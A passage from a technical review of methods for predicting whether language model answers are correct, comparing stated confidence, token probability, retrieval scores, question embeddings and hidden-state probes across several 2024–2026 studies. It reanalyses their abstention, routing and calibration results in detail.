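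Kim and Kang ran a test that comes closer to separating the two. For each question, they showed the model the correct answer in one case and another model's wrong answer in the other, and had it state only the probability that the answer was correct. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence. They rated it higher than the wrong answer in 32 percent of pairs, the same in 46 percent and lower in 22 percent. If ties count as half, the within-question AUROC is 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the models' own answers across questions.

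The gap between 0.55 and 0.70 may overstate how much of the signal comes from the question. The test required questions that another model had got wrong, and the model under test answered only 24 percent of them correctly. A model can't be expected to recognise a correct answer when it lacks the relevant information. The wording of the supplied answer also affected confidence. On TriviaQA, confidence was 0.114 higher for the main listed form of a correct answer than for an equally correct alternative.

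On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own mistake about as much confidence as the correct answer, and 0.044 more than another model's mistake. This could mean that stated confidence partly measures how committed the model is to an answer. A survey can't distinguish that commitment from knowledge that the answer is right, because it records confidence and outcomes without changing anything inside the model. It also can't show whether confidence helps predict errors beyond what the question's features already predict. Testing that requires measuring both on the same items and controlling for the features.

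## Confidence, retrieval scores and question embeddings tested on the same questions

Two studies from 2026 compare a model's confidence with a retrieval score and a question embedding on the same questions. Kumaran and colleagues used these signals to predict whether a model would decline to answer. Nguyen, in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, used them to predict whether a model's answer would be right. Confidence was the best predictor in both studies, by a wide margin for abstention but a small one for correctness. In the correctness study, a classifier trained on question embeddings did almost as well on questions similar to its training set. The retrieval score did badly in both studies, probably because of how the researchers built it.

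### Predicting when a model declines to answer

Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA several times. In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options. Their calibrated confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. In Phase 2, the models answered the same questions but could abstain as a fifth option. The researchers warned them in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

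The main analysis is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of abstaining from several predictors at once:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})=\sigma\Bigl(\beta_0+\beta_C\,\text{Conf}+\beta_D\,\text{Diff}+\beta_R\,\text{Ret}+\sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_{E_i}\,\text{Emb}_i\Bigr)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Conf is the calibrated confidence from Phase 1, and Diff is the share of twenty GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. Ret is the retrieval score, and the ten Emb terms are the components of the question embedding. A negative coefficient means that higher values are associated with fewer abstentions. Because the regression estimates all the coefficients together, it tests whether each signal helps predict abstention when the others are included.

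The search used to compute the retrieval score found usable Wikipedia text for only 680 of the 1,000 questions, and the other 320 got a score of 0. The ten embedding components keep only 23 percent of the variance, so the regression does not use most of the information in the embedding.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Pseudo-R² measures how much better the regression fits than one that predicts the same abstention rate for every question. The standardised coefficient is the effect of raising a predictor by one standard deviation, with the others held fixed.

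| Predictor | Pseudo-R² alone | Standardised coefficient, all predictors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 0.106 | −0.99 | below 10⁻²⁵ |
| Difficulty | 0.019 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Question embedding | 0.017 | 0.11 (strongest component) | below 10⁻⁴ |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence has about ten times the effect of any alternative. That is right for difficulty and the retrieval score, but the figure for the strongest embedding component seems to be a mistake. The supplement lists the same coefficient (0.106) and standard error (0.026) for this component before standardisation. With 1,000 questions, a standardised predictor should have a standard error of about 0.07, and the retrieval score's is 0.075. Multiplying 0.07 by the component's z-value of 4.04 gives a standardised coefficient of about 0.28. Confidence would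 then have three to four times the component's effect.

Confidence's lead is also smaller for Gemma. Difficulty alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.026. Adding confidence raised it to 0.084, and adding the two question features instead, the retrieval score and the embedding, also gave 0.084. The question features used eleven coefficients and confidence used one, so more of their improvement may come from fitting noise. Still, confidence didn't have the clear advantage for Gemma that it had for the other three models. For DeepSeek, the corresponding values were 0.139 with confidence and 0.034 with the question features, and for Qwen, 0.088 and 0.055.

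Confidence has an advantage in this test because it comes from the same model on nearly the same prompt. The option GPT-4o chose in Phase 1 was still its most probable real option in 82 percent of Phase 2 trials. The retrieval score and the embedding contain no information about GPT-4o. A pseudo-R² of 0.106 leaves most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

Temperature scaling improved the prediction. A regression that combined GPT-4o's calibrated confidence with the other predictors had a pseudo-R² of 0.153, compared with 0.063 when it used the raw probabilities instead. The full regression in the table above has a value of 0.139, so the two analyses aren't identical. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that scaling recovers the model's internal confidence more accurately. A simpler explanation is that an overconfident model's raw probabilities bunch up near 1, where a logistic regression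 can't make much use of small differences, and scaling spreads them out. The advantage remained after Kumaran and colleagues standardised both measures, but standardising shifts and rescales all the values equally, so it doesn't undo the bunching.

The paper also estimates that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77 percent. It attributes this figure to the regression with confidence alone, but the coefficients of that regression give 56 percent. The 77 percent figure is consistent with the coefficients of the regression with all the predictors.

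### Why predicting abstention is not predicting error

The response shares in the study suggest that models did not abstain mainly on questions they would get wrong, so a good predictor of abstention may not be a good predictor of error. The last column below shows an estimate of how often each model would have been right on the questions it declined, assuming that its accuracy on the questions it did answer was the same in both phases.

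| Model | Accuracy with no abstention option | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy rose by only about five points. It would probably have answered about 60 percent of the declined questions correctly. (The accuracies on answered questions come from the response shares. The text of the paper gives 60.5 percent for Gemma and 73.1 percent for Qwen, which don't match those shares.)

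The difficulty score is further evidence that abstention and error are different outcomes. It is the share of twenty runs in which GPT-4o answered a question correctly, so it should predict whether GPT-4o will do so again. Its mean of 0.66 and standard deviation of 0.32 imply an AUROC for correctness of nearly 0.9. But it barely predicts when GPT-4o abstains (pseudo-R² of 0.019). A regression on abstention can therefore rank a very good predictor of correctness near the bottom among predictors.

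The supplement also reports how well two measures, calibrated confidence and stated confidence, predicted correctness in Phase 1. The table compares this with how well they predicted abstention in Phase 2, in regressions that include difficulty, the retrieval score and the embedding.

| Model | Correctness, AUROC: calibrated | Correctness, AUROC: stated | Abstention, pseudo-R²: calibrated | Abstention, pseudo-R²: stated |
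|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Stated confidence predicted correctness much less accurately than calibrated confidence for every model, and for three of them it was close to guessing. But it predicted abstention about as well as calibrated confidence did, and better for Gemma and Qwen. Adding either measure to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction of abstention. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that models use two partly separate kinds of confidence when they decide whether to answer.

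Kumaran and colleagues also report higher AUROCs for calibrated confidence, from 0.81 for Gemma to 0.90 for GPT-4o. These come from the 1,000 questions used for temperature scaling, but a different sample of that size can't easily explain a drop from 0.90 to 0.746. The gap may arise because the higher AUROCs cover all four options for each question. A model can easily give a low probability to an option such as Golden Gate in a question about who won an award, which would raise the AUROC. The lower figures in the table are a safer guide to how well confidence predicts whether the chosen answer is right.

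The supplement doesn't report an AUROC for predicting correctness from either the retrieval score or the embedding. The only evidence is indirect and comes from the retrieval score, which has a correlation of 0.034 with the difficulty score. If retrieval scores had a roughly bell-shaped distribution for both correct and wrong answers, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.51 for GPT-4o's correctness. In this study, then, the retrieval score was almost no help in predicting which questions GPT-4o gets right.

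The embedding may do better. No single component has a correlation above 0.17 with difficulty, but the components are uncorrelated with one another, so their contributions add up. One component at 0.17 explains 3 percent of the variance in difficulty, and ten such components would explain 29 percent. The true figure must be between the two. A classifier on the whole embedding could therefore still be useful, even though each component correlates only weakly with difficulty.

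### Changing the model's confidence and the threshold

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because both depend on something else. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing Gemma's activations directly. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its probability for its best option was far above its probability for abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They subtracted the average activations for the small-gap questions from those for the large-gap questions. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

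Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of 500 new questions. Averaged over the middle layers, it abstained on 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the steering effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and the real options, and 26 percent to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. I don't think the 67 percent means much. Gemma abstains when "5" has the highest probability, and the measured shift is the change in the gap between "5" and the best real option. That gap determines whether Gemma abstains almost by definition. The vector also came from questions sorted by the same gap, so it may represent a tendency to choose "5" as much as a belief about whether an answer is right.

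Accuracy changed much less than abstention. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, while its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. This implies that Gemma got about half of the additional questions right. Low-confidence steering therefore made Gemma decline many questions it could answer correctly, and Gemma was only slightly more likely to decline the ones it would get wrong.

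In Phase 4, the researchers changed the abstention rule by telling the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain if that probability was below a threshold *T*. They repeated the 1,000 questions with thresholds from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105. Adding the retrieval score raised this to 0.113, adding the embedding to 0.114, adding difficulty to 0.141 and adding confidence to 0.241.

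The retrieval score had a clearer effect here than in Phase 2. GPT-4o abstained less when the score was higher, and the score's standardised coefficient was 0.22 in size, compared with 1.09 for confidence. The reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷, but this is too small because the regression treats eleven trials of the same question as independent. If the repeats added no information, the z-value would fall from −8.5 to about −2.6, which would still be unlikely by chance.

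None of the models followed the threshold exactly. A model that did would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence equalled the threshold. At a confidence of 80 percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when the threshold was only 46 percent, so it abstained far more than the instruction required. The corresponding thresholds were about 54 percent for Gemma, 67 percent for Qwen and 76 percent for DeepSeek.

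The wording of the prompt also affected how often models abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100 percent.

### Predicting which answers are right

Nguyen's study began with the problem of deciding when a small model on a local computer should pass a question to a larger, more expensive one. This requires predicting whether the small model's answer is correct. Nguyen tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 931 to 999 MMLU-Pro questions each, and on 500 TriviaQA questions.

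The token-probability score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their probabilities. The self-assessment score is the probability that the model responds "YES" relative to "NO" when asked "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" This resembles P(True), except that the model hasn't proposed an answer yet. The sampling-agreement score is the word overlap between two answers. The retrieval score is the highest similarity between the question and any entry in a prepared collection of text.

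Nguyen also trained a logistic regression on 1,000 labelled questions for each model. It takes the question embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A second version also takes the retrieval score. The table gives the AUROCs for correctness on MMLU-Pro.

| Signal | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
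| Self-assessment | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Agreement between two answers | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.604 |
| Retrieval score | 0.426 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Classifier on the embedding | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 |
| Classifier on the embedding and retrieval score | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.676 |

Token probability is clearly better than the embedding classifier only for Qwen. For the other two models, the classifier ranks the answers about as well as token probability does, even though its only input is the question. The differences for those models are well within the uncertainty, since the 95 percent intervals extend about 0.035 on either side of each value. In predicting abstention, by contrast, confidence had a large lead.

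Nguyen also found that a classifier trained on Qwen's results could predict whether Llama's and Mistral's answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.663 to 0.675. Classifiers trained on those models' own results had almost the same AUROCs. The classifier therefore seems to learn which questions are hard for small models in general.

The labels are a weakness of the study. A program tried to extract the chosen letter from each MMLU-Pro reply, and when it failed, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the reply. Opus graded 74 percent of Qwen's replies, 76 percent of Llama's and 97 percent of Mistral's. In a check of 100 replies, Opus and another Claude model disagreed on 13.

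Nguyen argues that comparisons between signals remain valid despite this noise if the errors are symmetric. Random errors would keep the signals in the same order but shrink the differences between them. But the errors may not be random. A rambling reply could have low token probabilities and also be more likely to be misgraded, which would make token probability look better than it is.

### Why the retrieval score ranked answers backwards

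An AUROC of 0.42 is worse than guessing, so wrong answers tended to have higher retrieval scores than correct ones. Nguyen traces this to the collection, which contained 995 entries drawn from the same distribution as the test questions. Some of the hardest subjects had the highest similarity scores. Small models answered only 16.2 percent of law questions and 29.2 percent of engineering questions correctly, but the collection had text that closely resembled those questions.

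The retrieval score therefore partly indicated the subject. Law questions may resemble one another more than questions in other fields do, perhaps because they share legal vocabulary, which would raise their similarity scores without making them easier. A collection from an outside source could have produced a different pattern, but Nguyen didn't test one.

The retrieval score is still informative, because reversing it would give AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.59, slightly higher than Qwen's self-assessment. The classifier could have learned this reversal by giving the score a negative weight, but adding the score to the embedding left the AUROC almost unchanged for Qwen and Mistral and lowered it for Llama. The embedding probably already contained the same information about the subject.

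### How the embedding classifier did on new questions

Nguyen next applied the classifiers trained on MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA without retraining them. Their average AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.546, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.681 to 0.782, and that of self-assessment rose from 0.605 to 0.703.

Nguyen's explanation is that the classifier learns which regions of the embedding space contain easy questions, and these regions are specific to MMLU-Pro. Learning that the model often gets law questions wrong does little to help the classifier predict errors on questions about films or football. Token probability depends on how the model generates its answer, so it can still predict correctness when the questions change.

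This convincingly explains why the classifier did worse, but not why token probability improved. The answer format may have helped. TriviaQA answers are short, so the average token probability mostly covers the words that have to be right. MMLU-Pro replies were often in a format the program couldn't read, and some of their token probabilities may have reflected the wording around the answer. Kim and Kang's results also show that token probability can rank answers much better or worse depending on the prompt.

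The test covers only classifiers that had no labelled examples from the new dataset. Nguyen didn't train one on TriviaQA, so question embeddings may still predict correctness on trivia. Someone running a system with a stable set of topics could collect labels from those topics, and the MMLU-Pro results suggest that a classifier trained on them would predict correctness about as well as token probability does.

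The classifier is also a simplified stand-in for RouteLLM, a published system that decides which of two models should answer a question. Nguyen notes that the full system uses human preference data and more complex classifiers. The results therefore apply to a logistic regression on embeddings, and RouteLLM might do better.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that a supervised classifier trained on 1,000 examples "never exceeds the zero-shot signal", meaning token probability. In the main results for Llama, the classifier scores 0.662 and token probability scores 0.650. This contradicts the claim, although the difference is too small to show that the classifier is better.

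The experiment on training size has further exceptions. Each numbered column gives the AUROC of a classifier trained on that many questions.

| Model | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | about 1,000 | Token probability, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.757 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.470 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
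| Mistral-7B | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.678 |

Qwen's classifier beat token probability with 25 training questions, and Llama's did with 100 and 250. Qwen's result is probably luck, since its AUROC fell to 0.511 when the training set doubled. The AUROCs don't rise steadily with more data, and with about 1,000 questions they are lower than in the main results, by 0.044 for Qwen. This much variation between training runs makes small differences between the classifier and token probability hard to interpret. Overall, the results suggest that the classifier didn't reliably beat token probability.

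### Adding retrieved text to self-assessment

Nguyen also showed the model retrieved text before asking whether it could answer. The simplest version of this made self-assessment worse. When told that the search had found nothing relevant, the model tended to answer "NO" even to questions it could answer from memory.

The proposed fix, retrieval-conditional self-assessment, includes a passage only if its similarity to the question is above a threshold. Otherwise the model gets exactly the same prompt as it would without retrieval, so it can't tell that a search took place. The threshold made a large difference for Qwen on MMLU-Pro:

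| Prompt | AUROC for correctness | Questions with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 0.562 | 0% |
| Only text with similarity of at least 0.70 | 0.599 | 31% |
| Only text with similarity of at least 0.60 | 0.511 | 83% |

Passages only loosely related to the question seem to have confused the model. The AUROC rose by 0.037 with the stricter threshold. Nguyen reports a gain of 0.069 for Llama, but the table for this experiment covers only Qwen. The main results also list 0.562 as Qwen's score with the retrieval-conditional method, although in this experiment it is the score without retrieval.

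These gains may not carry over to other settings. Nguyen chose the threshold by looking at examples during development and tried only two values. The collection was also unusually close to the test questions. On TriviaQA, where the collection had 200 entries, only 2.6 percent of questions had a passage above the threshold, and the method brought no improvement.

The method is faster than token probability because the model doesn't have to generate an answer first. It took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 seconds for token probability. The embedding classifier took less than a millisecond.

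### How much the scores help in choosing a model

Nguyen tested whether token probability is useful in practice by ranking the MMLU-Pro answers by it and sending the lowest-ranked questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The middle column gives the resulting accuracy, averaged over the three small models. The last column gives the accuracy expected from sending the same number of randomly chosen questions.

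| Share sent to the larger model | Accuracy, lowest token probability first | Expected accuracy, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Nguyen emphasises that sending 80 percent of the questions to the larger model preserves 94 percent of its accuracy, but choosing those questions at random would preserve 89 percent. Most of the improvement comes from using the larger model more often, and choosing by token probability adds at most four points at the levels tested.

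One reason is that the small models were wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so even a randomly chosen question is usually one they got wrong. The questions that the small models are least sure about may also be harder for the larger model. Token probability could be more useful on TriviaQA, where the small models were right 55 to 72 percent of the time and the AUROC was higher, but Nguyen doesn't report the corresponding results.

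### Combining the signals

Two weak signals can be useful together if their errors differ. Nguyen tested this by averaging the scores. For Qwen, the average of all the signals had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for token probability alone. Averaging token probability with self-assessment was also worse than token probability alone for all three models.

Simple averaging is a poor test of whether the signals complement one another because it gives every signal the same weight, including a retrieval score that is negatively correlated with correctness. A regression could give that score a negative or zero weight.

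Kumaran and colleagues fit a regression with all three predictors, but its outcome was abstention rather than correctness. Calibrated confidence predicted abstention beyond what their retrieval score and ten embedding components predicted. Nguyen's results show how well each signal ranks right and wrong answers by itself, and how the ranking changes on a new dataset. Neither study tests whether confidence, a retrieval score and a question embedding together predict correctness better than confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues could test this without collecting new data by rerunning their regression with correctness as the outcome, because they have the Phase 1 labels and all the predictors for the same 1,000 questions.

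### Why a weak retrieval score doesn't count against retrieval

Both retrieval scores measure how closely a text's subject matches the question's, so a text can get a high score without containing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used only the opening of each article, which makes this more likely. Their score could also be 0 when Wikipedia had the answer but the search failed.

Even a perfect measure of whether Wikipedia contains the answer might not predict whether a model answers correctly, because the models in these tests answered without retrieved documents. The retrieval score describes an outside collection, so it would predict correctness only to the extent that models are more accurate on well-documented subjects. A better test of that idea would measure how often a particular fact appears in text, rather than how closely a question resembles the opening of an article.

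Retrieval can also be very useful when its score doesn't predict whether the model's unaided answers are correct. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of questions right from memory and 80 percent right after reading a retrieved passage, and both figures are the same at every retrieval score. The score then has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness with or without the passage, although retrieval has doubled the model's accuracy. Neither study measured whether reading a passage improved the answers or checked whether a passage supported the particular answer the model gave. Checking for support could separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

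## Probes on hidden states compared with the model's confidence

A probe on a model's hidden states is usually better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether an answer is correct. On factual questions, its AUROC is often about 0.1 higher. The probe seems to detect mainly which questions the model can answer, and it is much worse at distinguishing a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

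Unlike Nguyen's classifier, which uses question embeddings, a probe uses the answering model's hidden states, so it could detect what that particular model has learned.

### How to build a probe

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to build probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

The researchers first had each model answer 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA. A larger model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 samples by hand. The labels need to be accurate because a probe learns whatever separates the answers labelled right from those labelled wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that a 224-token limit on answers made a model look right on only 61 percent of a set of school maths problems. With a 448-token limit, 94 percent of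 its readable answers were right. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run would partly learn which answers run long.

The next step is to choose which token and layer to probe. Xi and colleagues used the last token before the final answer, after the chain of thought. They chose the layer by comparing probes on separate TriviaQA questions, and the best layers were about 60 to 65 percent of the way through each model. Choosing the layer on the test questions would inflate the result, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

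They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the vector of learned weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds weights that make the observed labels probable, but penalizes large weights. A hidden state has thousands of activations, so without the penalty the probe could fit the training questions almost perfectly and do badly on new ones.

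Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose a hidden state had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The direction is then (2, −1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). A new question with the hidden state (4, 1) scores 4.5/√5, or about 2.0, which puts it well on the side of the right answers. This score isn't a probability, so it has an AUROC but no ECE.

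Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate design in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. They push each final hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely and record how the model's output changes over five steps. A small neural network then predicts correctness from these measurements. On four models and three versions of the MMLU benchmark, they report an average AUROC 0.06 higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

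The last step is to test the probe on new questions, and ideally on new datasets. If the data include several answers to each question, all the answers to the same question have to go in either the training set or the test set. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results partly because rows built from the same source item ended up in both sets.

### Reading before or after the answer

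A probe on the last token of the question can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. If a model answers the Rosenblatt question twenty times, the hidden state at that token is the same each time, so the probe's within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, like that of a retrieval score. A probe on a later token can also use information about the particular answer.

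Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained the same kind of probe at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer, using Qwen3 8B and questions in French. The AUROC was 0.73 at the question position and 0.82 at the answer position on translated search questions, and 0.71 and 0.78 on open-ended versions of MMLU questions.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar improvement for five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. He also tried to get some of the benefit before the model answers. He trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from hidden states before the answer. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting correctness.

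| Type of question | Probe before the answer | Second predictor, before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The second predictor ranks answers better than the first probe, although both use the same hidden states. A likely reason is that it learns from a score between 0 and 1, which contains more information than a right-or-wrong label. By these averages, it closes 58 percent of the gap for factual recall, 72 percent for logic and 53 percent for mathematics. Kale reports 66, 59 and 32 percent instead, perhaps because he averaged each model's own percentage. Reading the hidden state after the answer took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation.

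Kale also reports that the second predictor has a lower ECE with 25 training examples than an ordinary probe with 25 labels. But the second predictor's targets came from a probe trained on about 1,000 labelled answers, so it relied on more labelling than the ordinary probe did.

It is hard to define "before the answer" for reasoning models. Kirin first cut each response at the line that announces the final answer and read the hidden states up to that point. An audit then showed that 56 percent of the readable responses to a set of logic questions had stated the right conclusion before that line. A probe on such text may be checking a stated answer instead of predicting whether the model will reach the right one. The same probably applies to the probes of Xi and colleagues, since a finished chain of thought usually states the answer.

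### Comparisons with stated confidence

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of five kinds of signal, tested on eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The test used PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and other entities. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which also measures ranking but has a different chance level, equal to the share of right answers (here 11 to 27 percent). The probe was clearly the best predictor of correctness for all eight models, and most of the other signals were close to chance or below it.

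The comparison put the other signals at a disadvantage. Mahaut and colleagues asked the models for their confidence before they had answered, and half of the models had no instruction tuning and may not have followed the request. Their "sequence probability" was the probability of the question's own words, so the test is weak evidence about token-probability confidence. They also acknowledge that training on labels gave the probe an advantage. They expected stated confidence to catch up as models got better at following instructions.

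In the open models that Kale tested two years later, stated confidence was still a worse predictor of correctness than the probe. Kale took the hidden state at the end of the prompt that asked for a confidence, so the probe and the stated number came from nearly the same point in the model's processing. For factual recall, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.11 before the answer and 0.10 after it. For logic, it was higher by 0.09 and 0.15, and for mathematics by only 0.05 and 0.07.

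These gains might be smaller for the strongest models, because a probe has less room to improve on stated confidence that already ranks answers well. Outside researchers can't probe those models, but in Kale's tests the stated confidence of the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved more than that of the open models once they had worked through a problem. On mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for the closed models and from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open ones.

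Xi and colleagues found gains of about the same size in AUROC and much larger ones in ECE. They sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from four datasets, and applied the probe trained on TriviaQA to the other three without retraining. On EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B was right 27 percent of the time, the ECE was 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe, and the AUROCs were 0.812 and 0.913. On NQ-open, a set of search questions, the ECE was 0.436 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the probe, and the AUROCs were 0.705 and 0.826.

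In one case, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the model's answer at 0.665, which is lower than the stated confidence but still above 0.5, when it should have been below.

Some responses didn't include a usable number for the model's confidence. On NQ-open, only 72 percent of Qwen3-14B's responses had one, whereas the probe scored all of them. The two AUROCs therefore come from partly different sets of answers.

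The probe also separated correct from incorrect multiple-choice answers better than stated confidence did. A probe trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.857 for Qwen3-14B's answers to new MMLU questions, compared with 0.729 for stated confidence. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.828 for the probe and 0.697 for stated confidence.

### How much the labels help

The difference in ECE between 0.529 and 0.014 is not a fair measure of what the hidden states contain, because only the probe was fitted to right-or-wrong labels. Xi and colleagues used thousands of them, and a logistic regression fitted that way has roughly the right average confidence on similar questions. For a fairer test, they used the same labels to correct the model's stated confidence with isotonic regression. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-14B.

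| Signal | TriviaQA | Average of the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.056 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling removes the probe's advantage in ECE but leaves the AUROC of stated confidence at 0.825, so AUROC is the better measure of whether the hidden states add anything. A predictor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. In the study by Kyriakou and colleagues, a baseline built only from the model's accuracy on the training questions had an ECE of 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Their probe was far more useful, although its ECE was worse, between 0.12 and 0.14 on French search questions.

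The other three datasets are more informative. Qwen3-14B was right only 26 percent of the time on them, and the rescaled confidence was still much too high, probably because the rescaling maps a typical stated confidence to the model's 73 percent accuracy on TriviaQA. The probe gave lower scores to the harder questions without being trained on any labels from them. Its Brier score on EntityQuestions was 0.097. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy there would score 0.196, so matching the average can't explain the probe's result.

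Training could still raise the probe's AUROC, since labels also let it learn which differences matter. Xi and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on features that don't require hidden states: response length, number of hesitations, stated confidence and token probability. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, better than stated confidence alone. On the other datasets it averaged 0.697, slightly worse than stated confidence at 0.715, while the probe averaged at least 0.79. Labels alone therefore don't explain the probe's lead on new datasets.

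Token probability predicted correctness poorly in this study, with an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA. Its average seems to have been about 0.98 there and about 0.95 on the other datasets, although the model's accuracy fell from 73 to 26 percent. Once the model has stated an answer in its chain of thought, it only has to copy it, so the probability of those words is a weak indicator of whether the answer is true.

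### New datasets and languages

A probe that had only learned which TriviaQA questions are hard should fail on other datasets, as Nguyen's embedding classifier did. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last token of TriviaQA questions and a logistic regression on 3,072-dimensional question embeddings, then applied both to five other datasets. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC for correctness, averaged over the six models.

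| Dataset | Stated confidence | Question embedding | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training set) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

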